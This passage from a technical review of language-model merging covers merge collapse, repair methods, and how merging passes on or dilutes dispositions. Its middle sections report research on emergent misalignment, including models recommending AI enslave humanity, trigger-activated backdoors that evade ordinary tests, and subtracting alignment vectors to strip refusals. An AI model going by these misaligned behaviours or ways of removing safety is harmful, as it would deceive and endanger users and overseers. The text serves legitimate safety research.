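This is the variance of the changes across the parents. Changes of +1.0 and 0 also give 0.25, so the signs need not be opposite. In that case the weight changed in only one parent, and averaging halves the change.

Cancellation alone can't explain a collapse below the base model. If every change canceled completely, the merge would be the base model, which solves 82.8% of GSM8K. The mathematics and coding parents also disagreed in sign on only about 42% of the weights, fewer than the 50% expected from unrelated task vectors. Partial cancellation could still do harm if it removes some changes and leaves others that depend on them.

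The size of the update matters a great deal. When the researchers multiplied the whole averaged update by one small number, leaving 2.2% of its length, the merge scored 68.1, level with the base. But size can't be the full explanation either, since the parents moved much further from the base and still worked. The cosine between their task vectors was 0.26. For two task vectors of equal length, half of their average is then

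½ · √((1 + 0.26)/2) ≈ 0.40

times as long as either one. So the merge that solved 22% of GSM8K was closer to the base than its parents were. Each parent's changes had developed together during training, and a fraction of one set mixed with a fraction of another evidently doesn't work in the same way.

Collapse may not require two different parents. The difference between the coding model and its instruction-tuned version was about 1/22 as large as the difference between the coding and mathematics models. Merging the first two was therefore nearly the same as adding half of the coding model's feed-forward changes to the base. The merge scored 39.3, while the base scored 68.1 and the coding model 64.8. This looks like a loss barrier between the coding model and its base. Such a barrier is plausible because developers often make coding models by continued pre-training, which moves the weights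 much further than ordinary fine-tuning. Adding each parent's feed-forward changes to the base separately would show how much of the damage occurs without combining two parents.

Another cause is that layers receive inputs they were not trained on. Buzzega, Salami and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges*, explain how this affects a method called RegMean. For each layer, RegMean chooses the merged weights W that minimize

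‖WX₁ − W₁X₁‖² + ‖WX₂ − W₂X₂‖² + …,

where Wᵢ is parent i's weight matrix and Xᵢ holds the inputs that this layer receives inside parent i. In the merged network, however, the earlier layers have changed too, so the layer receives different inputs. Its output is then wrong for two reasons, and the next layer gets an even less familiar input.

In merges of eight image classifiers, Buzzega and colleagues found that this mismatch rose sharply with depth and was larger in the larger network. To correct it, they merge the first layer, run data through it, use the outputs to merge the second, and so on. This method outperformed existing ones, by a large margin for LoRA adapters. Song and Zheng describe related work in which correcting activation statistics lowered the apparent barrier between networks.

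The errors may grow only moderately. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) measured how far the activations of merged image models were from those of their parents on 20 tasks. The relative error peaked at 2.08 times its starting value with RegMean and at about 1.7 times with the paper's own method. Errors of this kind probably contribute to the collapse of merged language models, but these measurements come from image models and don't show how much they contribute.

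### Averaging first, then shrinking

PRISM, the repair method from Lee and colleagues, reverses the order used by TIES and DARE, which thin out each task vector before combining them. It works as follows:

1. Scale the task vectors to the length of the shortest and average them.
2. In each layer, calculate σ, the square root of the average interference.
3. Set a threshold λ = σ√(2 ln n), where n is the number of merged weights in the layer. With about 100 million weights, λ is roughly six times σ.
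4. Set every averaged change smaller than λ to zero and move the others toward zero by λ. With λ = 0.5, for example, changes of 0.7, −0.6 and 0.3 become 0.2, −0.1 and 0.
5. If less than 0.1% of the changes in a weight matrix survive, lower its threshold to the size of the smallest change in the top 0.1%.
6. Multiply the result by the usual coefficient and add it to the base.

PRISM skips the shrinking when less than a tenth of the interference comes from opposing changes, because one parent's unopposed changes may contain useful knowledge. It therefore left both the mathematics and finance merge and the merge of two coding models broken.

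The repair brought the other five destructive merges back to within about half a point of the base but recovered little of what the parents had learned. The repaired mathematics and coding merge solved 30.2% of MATH-500, below the base's 38.2% and far below the mathematics parent's 53.6%. It also scored below the base on HumanEval and MBPP. It did better than the base only on the programming tests with the chat-style prompt, by one to three points.

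This is not surprising, since the repaired update was only 2.2% as long as the plain average. The control that shrank all changes equally to that length avoided collapse just as well, and at full strength it scored higher, 68.0 against PRISM's 64.8, but PRISM kept slightly more programming ability. The careful calculation of the threshold λ also made little difference in this merge, because so few changes passed it that the 0.1% rule applied instead in every layer. Doubling or tripling the threshold produced an identical merged model.

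### The recipe or the parents?

Whether a merge collapses can depend on the merging method. With coefficients of about 0.25, TIES solved 67.2% of GSM8K problems, while the plain merge solved 22.0%. The success of the Japanese mathematics merge also depended on the method. Without a search, TIES scored below every parent and stacking layers scored zero.

A more elaborate merging method can lower accuracy where a simpler one raises it. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged up to twelve public versions of each of four language models. With all twelve, task arithmetic raised average accuracy on 16 tests by 1.0 point over the base model. Iso-C, a newer method that gives equal strength to all the main directions of the combined update, lowered it by 5.4 points with the same parents and moved the weights much further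 from the base.

Shrinking the update can always prevent a merge from collapsing below the base model, because it eventually gives back the base model. Keeping the parents' skills is harder and depends more on the choice of parents. Lee and colleagues merged the mathematics and coding models with five methods, and no merge at any coefficient they tried solved more than 32.6% of MATH-500, which is below the base model's score.

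Cao and colleagues tried to show how the choice of parents affects a merge by replacing one adapter. In one group of eight adapters, one task lost 70.8% under TIES. They swapped that task's adapter for others whose internal activations were more similar to the rest of the group, and the worst loss fell to 17.8% in one new group and 19.1% in another. However, the swap also removed the failing task from the test. The worst loss among the other seven tasks was only 15.5% in the original group, so the experiment doesn't show that the new adapters caused less interference.

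Lee and colleagues ran a better experiment, keeping the merge recipe the same and changing only the parents' training. They continued pre-training two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web text and one on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the merge scored 55.4, close to the base model's 56.1. They then trained both copies on about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each parent improved in its own field, with perplexity falling from 16.7 to 12.2 on Japanese and from 7.2 to 7.0 on biomedical text, but the merge's score fell to 35.8. More intensive training can therefore make two parents unmergeable while improving both by their developers' own measure. Some of the drop may have occurred because the parents forgot general skills during this training. The reported results can't rule this out, since they cover each parent only in its own field.

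## Personas, refusals and misaligned tendencies after a merge

Merging can change a model's abilities and also its dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing harmful requests or flattering users. Determining whether a merge created a disposition requires checking the parents first, which is easy to forget when the "merge" is one task vector added to a base model. Adding that vector with a coefficient of 1 gives the fine-tuned parent, so if a merge with a coefficient of 0.6 refuses less often than the base, the parent may refuse even less.

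### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have followed emergent misalignment through a merge more closely than any other disposition. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. It is still unclear how the behavior spreads from one task to others.

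The apparent purpose of the bad code affects whether training on it causes broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper on the effect, found no broad misalignment when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The paper also describes models trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. These models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a parent model can pass ordinary tests and still have the misaligned tendency.

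### Merging one or two misaligned parents

Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, one of each for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the four adapters makes its model broadly misaligned. Zhou and Rodolà measured this with eight general questions on subjects such as boredom, gender roles and ruling the world. The misalignment rate was the share of coherent answers that their judge model scored below a cutoff.

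Each merge was a weighted average of two adapters, and the second adapter's share, λ, varied across merges. In the table, a misaligned adapter is merged with either the other misaligned adapter or a benign one whose changes are scaled to the same length. Retention is the merge's misalignment rate divided by the weighted average of the parents' rates if the partner is misaligned, or by the misaligned parent's rate if the partner is benign.

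| Base model and partner | λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

When the misaligned adapter was merged with another misaligned adapter, retention of the misaligned behavior stayed between 83% and 96%, so merging preserved the behavior but did not amplify it. When it was merged with a benign adapter, the behavior fell much faster than the misaligned adapter's share of the mix. An equal mix kept half of the misaligned adapter's changes but only about 1% of the behavior.

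The two results for an equal mix are surprising together. Half of the medical adapter produces almost no broad misalignment when the rest of the mix is benign, yet half of it plus half of the financial adapter retains 95% of the broad misalignment on Qwen. The financial adapter may account for much of this, because it is harder to dilute. When Zhou and Rodolà mixed in random changes at λ = 0.25, it kept 87% of its broad misalignment on Qwen, while the medical adapter kept 38%. Alternatively, the two halves may push the model in a similar direction, and the behavior may appear only when the total push is strong enough. If so, two half-strength adapters could each look almost harmless, and adding them with coefficients of 1 would give a misaligned model. Zhou and Rodolà didn't test such a pair. The experiment would take little compute, and a positive result would show that a merge can have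 a disposition that ordinary tests miss in both parents.

### Why a merge can look safer than it is

The adapters also show a narrow harmful behavior: they give bad advice in the field they were trained on. Zhou and Rodolà measured this with versions of the same eight questions set in that field, such as how a financial advisor can make a quick buck. When they diluted the medical adapter on Qwen with the benign one at λ = 0.4, it kept 37% of the narrow behavior but only 10% of the broad one. Across four adapters and seven mixing shares, the broad behavior faded significantly more than the narrow one in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly less in none. Two other benign partners, a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter, gave the same count on Llama.

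A developer who merges a suspicious adapter into a benign mixture and then tests the result with general questions may miss the harm that remains. Suppose the original adapter gave misaligned answers to 20% of general questions. If the merge retains a tenth of that rate, the merged model gives misaligned answers to 2%, and a test with 50 such questions would find none more than a third of the time. The model could still often give dangerous answers to medical questions.

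With some partners there is no such gap. Merging in even a 10% share of the retrieval adapter at its natural size, without scaling it to match, removed both behaviors.

Zhou and Rodolà think the narrow behavior lasts longer because the adapter stores it more redundantly. Different starting rates could also produce the gap, and the practical warning holds under either explanation. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 60% of medical questions and 20% of general ones, and merging cuts the odds of a bad answer tenfold in both cases. The rates fall to 13% and 2.4%, so the narrow behavior keeps 22% of its original rate and the broad one keeps 12%, even though merging cut the odds equally.

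The merge method also affects how much of each behavior remains. The table shows retention with a benign partner at λ = 0.2.

| Method | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55% | 70% | 44% | 69% |
| DARE | 56% | 76% | 43% | 69% |
| Keeping only the largest changes | 40% | 70% | 37% | 61% |
| DARE-TIES | 39% | 59% | 33% | 49% |
| TIES | 26% | 50% | 14% | 36% |

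TIES, which Yadav and colleagues designed to protect the parents' skills, reduced both behaviors more than any other method. Its merges still gave narrow harmful answers at a third to a half of the original rate, and these may be harder to notice because the broad misbehavior that serves as a warning sign was also weaker.

In a separate test without a merge partner, keeping the largest quarter of an adapter's changes on Qwen preserved 74% of the broad behavior, while keeping a random quarter preserved none. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that the behavior depends on the large changes, and that merging removes it by altering the direction of the update rather than its size. But dropping changes at random without rescaling the rest, as they seem to have done, also shrinks the adapter's average effect to a quarter. DARE, which does rescale, preserved about as much as the linear merge, so size probably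 matters more than they conclude.

The judging was reasonably reliable. A second judge model agreed well with the first on 621 answers (κ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and one human annotator agreed on 90% of 62 answers. A bigger limitation is that each dilution result rests on about 1,400 answers to only eight questions, so the results may not hold for other questions. The researchers wrote the financial questions themselves and consider the medical results the stronger evidence.

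### Dispositions that switch on suddenly

Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, found a much sharper change in a far larger merge, which combined two DeepSeek models with 671 billion weights each. One parent, R1, writes out its reasoning between two markers before it answers, while the other, V3-0324, does not. The researchers forced every answer to begin with the opening marker and counted how often the model produced the closing one. Merges with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually produced the closing marker, and merges with a smaller share generally didn't. The average score on competition mathematics and a conversation test rose gradually over the same range.

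A simple model shows how a small change in a merge coefficient can have such an effect. Suppose the merge uses the second of two styles with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where the score s rises linearly from −20 in one parent to +20 in the other. When the second parent's share is 45%, s is −2 and the probability is 12%. At 55%, the probability is 88%. Outside this narrow range, the merge behaves almost exactly like one of its parents. A mathematics score changes more smoothly because it averages over many problems and many steps, each with its own tipping point.

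Both styles already existed in a parent, so the switch isn't a new disposition. But because of the switch, researchers may learn little about one merge from tests of another with slightly different coefficients.

The model TNG released, R1T Chimera, takes its routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. Routed experts are blocks of weights, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The merged model performed about as well as R1 with about 40% fewer output tokens. Klagges and colleagues describe its reasoning as more compact and orderly than its parents'. The token counts support "compact", at least compared with R1, but "orderly" is an impression.

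Most claims about the personas of popular merges are anecdotes of this kind. TNG (2025) called its next merge, R1T2, "a nice persona to talk to". OpenRouter's *TNG* page quotes the makers' view that another Chimera has "a creative and pleasant personality". These are developers' opinions of their own products, with no comparison to the parent models. TNG's model card has a more useful observation, based on measurements by SpeechMap.ai, a project that tests which contentious requests chatbots will answer. R1T2 was much more reserved than the first Chimera, but less so than R1-0528. R1-0528 is one of R1T2's three parents but was not a parent of the first Chimera, so the shift looks inherited.

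### Personality vectors

Personas that are added deliberately are easier to study. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on dialogues that showed a high or low level of each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). This produced ten task vectors, called personality vectors, and each was added to the original model with coefficients α from 0.1 to 2. The merged models were interviewed with a 44-item personality questionnaire, and a GPT model scored their answers from 1 to 5. The correlation between α and the trait's score was above 0.9. Merging could set agreeableness anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9, while a method that adjusts individual neurons reached only 3.0 to 4.2. Scores on instruction-following tests stayed stable.

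At α = 1 the model is the fine-tuned parent, and below 1 it is a diluted version of that parent. Above 1, the trait is stronger than in either parent. With low agreeableness at α = 1, the model wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it reach its goals. At α = 2 it wrote "you're just a pawn in my game". The questionnaire barely captures this change because the parent already scored 1.33 and the lowest possible score is 1.

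Combining traits was less precise. The researchers made all 32 combinations of high and low levels of the five traits. They gave the five vectors a shared coefficient between 0.1 and 0.4, because instruction following suffered when the coefficients totaled more than 2. The average correlation between intended and measured traits was 0.58 with task arithmetic and 0.65 when they added DARE. A prompt describing the desired personality did better, with a correlation of 0.83.

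Sun and colleagues blame interference for the correlation's fall from 0.9 to 0.58, since all ten vectors had cosines above 0.3 with one another. Even vectors for opposite traits have much in common, probably a general conversational style, and adding five vectors adds this shared part five times. But the fall exaggerates the problem, because a correlation gets weaker when one variable has a narrower range, and the coefficients now went only up to 0.4. With the same measurement noise, the narrower range alone would lower a correlation of 0.9 to between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on whether the original figure combined the high and low vectors.

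Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the trait, as expected. The paper reports that subtracting a low-trait vector raised it, but in its figures all five traits score lower than in the original model. For example, agreeableness fell from 4.24 to 3.60 after the researchers subtracted the vector for low agreeableness. The models also began to answer with disclaimers that an AI has no feelings. Sun and colleagues suggest that subtraction removes the shared conversational style along with the trait, which fits both the lower scores and the disclaimers.

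Traits can also combine with a character. A model fine-tuned to play Beethoven scored 2.4 on extraversion, and 3.9 after the researchers added the high-extraversion vector. Asked whether it was ever shy, the original model described a shy childhood, while the merged model replied that it was a genius. Neither parent was an extraverted Beethoven, so the merge combined dispositions in the way that other merges combine abilities. The result is unsurprising, though, because each parent openly had half of the combination. *Fusian* (2026) extends this kind of control by saving a series of adapters as a trait develops during training, then training a small network to mix them until the trait reaches a chosen strength.

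### Refusal

Work on merging and refusal began with the worry that one unsafe parent could make the merged model unsafe. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. To prevent this, they generated examples of safe behavior and used them when optimizing the merge. Later methods often need less data. Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*, added an alignment vector to medical and financial models, which became much safer and lost little or none of their expertise. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning also limits the loss of safety. Song and Zheng point out that subtracting the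 alignment vector can remove safety. Subtracting all of it restores the model from before safety training.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested how adding a skill affects refusal. They merged either a mathematics adapter or an "uncensored" model, fine-tuned to refuse less, into three instruction-tuned models. The table shows how often models merged by task arithmetic complied with 50 harmful requests, as agreed by two judge models. A coefficient of 1 gives the parent itself.

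| Base model and addition | Base | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 (parent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 24% | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncensored | 24% | 30% | 52% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 20% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uncensored | 20% | 24% | 30% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 50% | 54% | 64% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B, uncensored | 50% | 52% | 58% | 68% |

Only two merges fall outside the range between the base and the parent, by one answer on Qwen and three on Mistral, which could easily be chance. The merges plainly inherited the uncensored model's effect. On Mistral, a parent with a harmless purpose can weaken refusal too, but that parent already had the damage before any mixing. The apparent safety gain from mathematics on the other two models is mostly a scoring artifact, because the judges had wrongly counted some answers to copyright requests as violations.

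Refusal weakened fairly evenly in these merges. In another test on Qwen with 400 requests, the base complied with 20%, a different uncensored parent with 63%, and their merge at a coefficient of 0.6 with 47%. A straight line between base and parent would give 46%. The response to each request may still switch abruptly from refusal to compliance at its own coefficient, with the average over all requests forming a smooth curve.

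These merges each had only one task vector. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two parents with different safety training, giving them equal weight, in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to rate how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

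| Model | Harm ratings correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% |
| Rating parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 19.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 27.1% |

The merges refused almost as often as the refusing parent and nearly lost the ability to rate harm. Like the refusing parent, they also refused harmless prompts. This behavior would be new to someone who had tested only the rating parent.

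The researchers attribute the imbalance to the size of the task vectors. The two vectors were almost orthogonal, but the refusing parent's was four to five times longer in every layer, probably because it had trained on 262,000 examples and the other on about 9,000. When they retrained the refusing parent on 9,000 examples, the linear merge refused 58.8% of jailbreaks, down from 81.1%, but its ratings were still only 10.5% correct. So size explains some of the refusal's dominance but not the loss of the ratings. The researchers did not test the rating parent's task vector alone at half strength. If that also fails, the ability was lost because the vector was halved, not because refusal overwrote it.

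### Merging back toward the base model

Mixing an instruction-tuned model with its own pre-trained base is another way to change its dispositions. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this mainly to correct overconfidence. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by the model's confidence and compares confidence with accuracy:

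ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 40% of the time has an ECE of 0.5.

The table gives their results for Gemma-3-12B, where λ is the instruction-tuned model's share.

| Measure | Base (λ = 0) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Instruction-tuned (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
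| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 42.4% | 44.3% | 43.2% | 41.4% | 39.8% |
| MMLU-Pro ECE | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Instructions followed (IFEval) | 19.4% | 40.7% | 55.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| ToxiGen safety score | 43.2 | 43.3 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| WMDP hazardous knowledge | 56.2 | 58.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 56.4 |

Calibration error stayed close to a straight line between the two parents, as a diluted disposition would, but the merge at 0.4 was more accurate than either parent. When extrapolated beyond the instruction-tuned model, the merged model still followed 75.4% of instructions at λ = 1.1 but only 10.3% at λ = 2, a coefficient at which personality vectors worked well.

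At λ = 0.9, the model still followed nearly as many instructions as the instruction-tuned parent, but it had already lost about 65% of that parent's safety advantage over the base model, as measured by ToxiGen. A developer who checked only usefulness would miss this loss of safety.

It is less clear that these merges would write more toxic text. ToxiGen is a dataset for detecting hate speech, although Hu and colleagues describe the test as one of generated toxicity. In the standard version of the test in the evaluation software they used, the model judges whether a given statement is hateful. The score also stays at 43.2 or 43.3 from the base model to λ = 0.5, as it would if the model gave the same answer to every item. The drop may therefore mean that the merges are worse at recognizing hate speech, or answer in the wrong format, rather than that they produce more of it.

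Hu and colleagues' figures don't quite support their argument that a merge is at least as safe as its publicly available base. On Qwen2.5-7B, all nine merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, slightly below the base's 60.3 and far below the instruction-tuned model's 82.8. All nine Gemma merges also showed slightly more hazardous knowledge than either parent. These scores fall outside the parents' range by at most about 2.5 points, and the Gemma increase probably reflects the same general gain in accuracy as on MMLU-Pro. But a merge's scores aren't guaranteed to fall between its parents' scores, so testing the base can't replace testing the merge.

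### Was any disposition new?

None of these experiments found a disposition in a merged model that careful tests had ruled out in both parents. Most of the changes were inherited, like the refusals in Gemma, or diluted, like emergent misalignment when the other parent was benign. Moving an instruction-tuned model back toward its base can also bring back a tendency of the base by weakening the effect of the training that suppressed it.

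The best candidates for new behavior are the exaggerated personalities at coefficients above 1 and the extraverted Beethoven. Both go beyond what either parent did, but they strengthen or combine traits that the researchers deliberately trained. The case of the two half-strength misaligned adapters would be more worrying, but it is still hypothetical.

This is weak evidence that new dispositions are rare, because the experiments were poorly suited to finding them. In nearly every one, the researchers chose parents with a known tendency and measured what happened to it. A test for new dispositions would have to ask the merged model a wide range of questions, look for behavior that nobody had anticipated, and only then check whether the parents and the base model behave the same way.

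## How well merged behavior can be predicted before testing

Researchers have had some success in predicting whether merged language models will collapse, and moderate success in ranking pairs of image models by the average score of their merge. The similarity of two parents has so far not predicted whether their merge will beat the better one. Nobody seems to have tested a way to predict whether a merge will have a disposition that no parent had.

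### The interference score

Lee and colleagues calculate a score for collapse from the weights alone, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a seven-billion-weight model. It builds on their measure of interference, the variance of the parents' changes at each weight. The derivation goes like this:

1. Suppose the changes that K parents made to a weight have a common part μ, and each parent adds its own disturbance: changeₖ = μ + ηₖ. Assume that the disturbances are independent, average zero and all have variance v.
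2. The average change is μ + (η₁ + … + η_K)/K. Variances of independent terms add up, so the disturbance in the average has variance Kv/K² = v/K.
3. The merge multiplies the average by a number c before adding it to the base. The disturbance in the merged weight then has standard deviation c√(v/K).
4. Nobody can observe v, so replace it with I, the measured interference averaged over all merged weights.

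The result is

score = c√(I/K).

The replacement in step 4 treats everything the parents don't share as noise, although some of it may be knowledge that only one parent has.

The collapsed merge of the mathematics and coding models, with two parents and c = 0.5, has a score of 4.25, compared with the researchers' threshold of 1.9 (scores are multiplied by 1,000 for readability). Ordinary fine-tuning changes a weight by at most about 0.002. If fine-tuning had changed every weight by that much in both parents, in opposite directions, the score would be only 0.7. A two-parent merge with c = 0.5 therefore needs much more heavily trained parents to cross the threshold.

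Lee and colleagues set the threshold after testing nine merges. Only two were destructive, both merges of Qwen mathematics and coding models, and any threshold between 0.23 and 4.25 would have separated them from the other seven. The researchers then kept the threshold fixed and predicted the outcomes of fourteen more merges before testing them.

| Prediction | Turned out destructive | Turned out harmless |
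|---|---|---|
| Destructive | 3 | 0 |
| Harmless | 2 | 9 |

Twelve predictions were right, whereas always predicting "harmless" would have been right nine times. Two of the three correct predictions of harm were easy, because they paired the same coding model with close relatives of the mathematics model and scored 4.24 and 4.17. The third, which is better evidence, was for the Japanese and biomedical models. The researchers trained these until their score passed the threshold, and the merge then collapsed as predicted. Across the 22 merges in the main comparison, the score exceeded the threshold for five of the seven destructive merges and none of the fifteen harmless ones.

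The Japanese and biomedical pair also shows how the score changes during training. Over eight checkpoints, up to a billion tokens for each parent, it grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. A random walk grows in the same way, so this is what one would expect if the two copies drifted apart in unrelated directions. The score at a billion tokens was 0.70. Extrapolating gives

(1.9/0.70)² ≈ 7.4

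billion tokens to reach the threshold, close to the researchers' own estimate of 7.5 billion. Nobody has tested this extrapolation, and it holds only for one learning rate. At five times that rate, the score rose to 5.19 within about another billion tokens.

### Disagreement or size?

The score failed to predict the two worst of the seven collapses. The merge of the mathematics and finance models scored only 0.65, and the merge of the coding model with its instruction-tuned version scored 0.19.

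The reason is that both parents can change a weight by the same large amount. Interference (I) is the mean squared change (P) minus the square of the mean change (S). If both parents moved a weight by +0.03, I is zero, but the merge still moves the weight a long way. This happened with the coding model and its instruction-tuned version, whose changes were nearly identical. The reported figures imply the same for the mathematics and finance models, whose interference was less than 2% of P, so that merge was also much like going halfway from the base to a single parent.

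Lee and colleagues also calculated the score with P or S in place of I. Both versions separated the destructive merges from the harmless ones in all 22 cases, and the lowest destructive score was more than twenty times the highest harmless one. With I, some destructive merges scored lower than some harmless ones. The size of the update therefore predicted collapse better than the parents' disagreement did. This comparison used known outcomes, so it needs a test on new merges.

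Lowering the threshold for the original score wouldn't solve the problem, because the mathematics and finance pair collapsed at 0.65 while the Japanese and biomedical pair merged harmlessly at a slightly higher 0.70. The researchers also screened 28 public pairs without a coding model. All scored below half the threshold, the highest at 0.85, but the collapse at 0.65 means that scores in this range offer little reassurance.

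The threshold isn't sharp either. Lowering c from 0.5 to 0.3 in the mathematics and coding merge reduces its score to 2.55, still above the threshold. But the resulting merge averaged 63.4, less than five points below the base, so it was neither destructive nor harmless by the researchers' definitions.

Measures of conflict in direction did worse than chance at identifying destructive merges. Lee and colleagues calculated the share of interference that comes from opposing changes, and a randomly chosen destructive merge had a higher share than a randomly chosen harmless one only 25% of the time. One reason is that this share tends to rise as a merge includes more parents, while each parent's coefficient usually falls. The merge of eight parents had the highest share, 72%, but scored 68.0, compared with 68.1 for the base model.

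### Distance between hidden states

Cao and colleagues also found that conflict between weights hardly predicts collapse. They took eight versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each fine-tuned on one GLUE task, and merged all 28 pairs with five methods. They compared the losses with four measures of conflict: the share of weights that changed in opposite directions, the cosine between the task vectors, and two measures of how much the changes differ relative to their total size. None of the twenty correlations was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.085.

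These results are compatible with Lee and colleagues' findings. All four measures are ratios, so doubling both task vectors leaves them unchanged but doubles the interference score. The two groups agree about ratios, and Cao and colleagues didn't test absolute size. Size may also matter less among their parent models, which all went through the same kind of fine-tuning.

What did correlate with the losses was the distance between the parents' hidden states, meaning their activations on the same inputs. The researchers ran five examples from each task through every model and measured the average distance d between the last-layer activations of each pair. They rescaled it to a similarity between 0 and 1:

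similarity = (d_max − d)/(d_max − d_min).

This correlated with the loss for four of the five methods, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.006. For the fifth, DARE, the p-value was 0.145. The 28 pairs come from only eight models, so the true p-values are probably higher.

For merges of all eight models, Cao and colleagues gave each task a difficulty score, which is 1 divided by its average similarity to the other tasks. WNLI, the pronoun task, scored 4.89 and QQP, the task on duplicate questions, scored 2.51. The other six scored between 1.47 and 1.78. WNLI and QQP also had the largest losses, even with the best method for each task. The correlation between difficulty and the loss with the best method is about 0.89 across all eight tasks. Without WNLI and QQP it drops to about 0.6, which could easily be chance with six tasks.

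WNLI may stand out because of how its answers are coded. The last layer comes just before the output, so its activations probably differ when one model is about to output "1" and the others "0". Knowing about a clash of answer formats before merging is useful, but the clash doesn't make the tasks deeply incompatible.

The difficulty score also failed to predict some severe losses. In one group of public adapters, a task with a score of 1.94 lost at least 40% with all three merging methods tested, while another with a score of 2.78 never lost more than about 16%. The researchers' statement that all collapsed tasks had much higher difficulty scores "without exception" is wrong, although the task with the largest loss did have the highest score in that group.

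### The rate-distortion theorem

Cao and colleagues support their measure with a theorem. Let Δ be the largest distance between the hidden states of any two parents, as a root mean square over inputs. Define a merge's distortion as the largest mean squared distance between its hidden states and those of any parent. According to the theorem, the smallest achievable distortion D* satisfies

Δ²/4 ≤ D* ≤ Δ² · n/(2(n + 1)),

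where n is the number of dimensions of the hidden state.

The lower bound is sound. If two parents are a distance Δ apart, any merge must be at least Δ/2 from one of them, so its squared distance from that parent is at least Δ²/4.

The upper bound uses Jung's theorem from 1901. If no two points in a finite set in n-dimensional space are more than Δ apart, the set fits inside a ball with a squared radius of at most Δ² · n/(2(n + 1)). A merge whose hidden states lay at the center of this ball would meet the bound. To show that such a merge exists, Cao and colleagues assume that every weighted average of the parents has an equally low training loss. From this they infer that each weighted average of the parents has hidden states equal to the same weighted average of the parents' hidden states.

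If this assumption covers the loss on all the tasks, it rules out the collapse that the theorem is meant to explain, because some weighted averages have a high loss in a collapse. The assumption also doesn't imply that hidden values average. In the earlier network with two weights, two parents that output 0 have an average that outputs 0.25x. If a later layer multiplies that value by zero, every choice of the two weights gives the same loss, but the merged network's hidden value is still 0.25x, while the average of the parents' hidden values is 0.

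The paper's introduction also presents the upper bound as a lower bound, with the claim that no weighted average can have a distortion below Δ² · n/(2(n + 1)). With thousands of dimensions, that is almost Δ²/2. But if hidden states average as the researchers assume, the midpoint of two parents has a distortion of exactly Δ²/4. The theorem gives Δ²/4 as the minimum attainable distortion, which is right for two parents but not in general. For N parents at equal distances from one another, the minimum is Δ²(N − 1)/(2N), or about 0.44Δ² for eight parents.

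The theorem's name comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much information one must transmit to keep errors below a given level. Here, the information is which parent the merged system should imitate. Cao and colleagues conclude that any distortion below D* requires at least log₂N bits, which is three bits for eight parents. But a single bit could select between two merges of four parents each, which would lower the distortion from 0.44Δ² to 0.375Δ² if the parents are equally far apart.

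A more practical objection is that distortion compares the merge with every parent on every input. A useful merge only has to resemble the mathematics parent on mathematics and the Japanese parent on Japanese, so it could have a large distortion without losing any ability. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which tasks can be merged, and the case for hidden-state distance depends on the correlations.

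### Ranking pairs of image models

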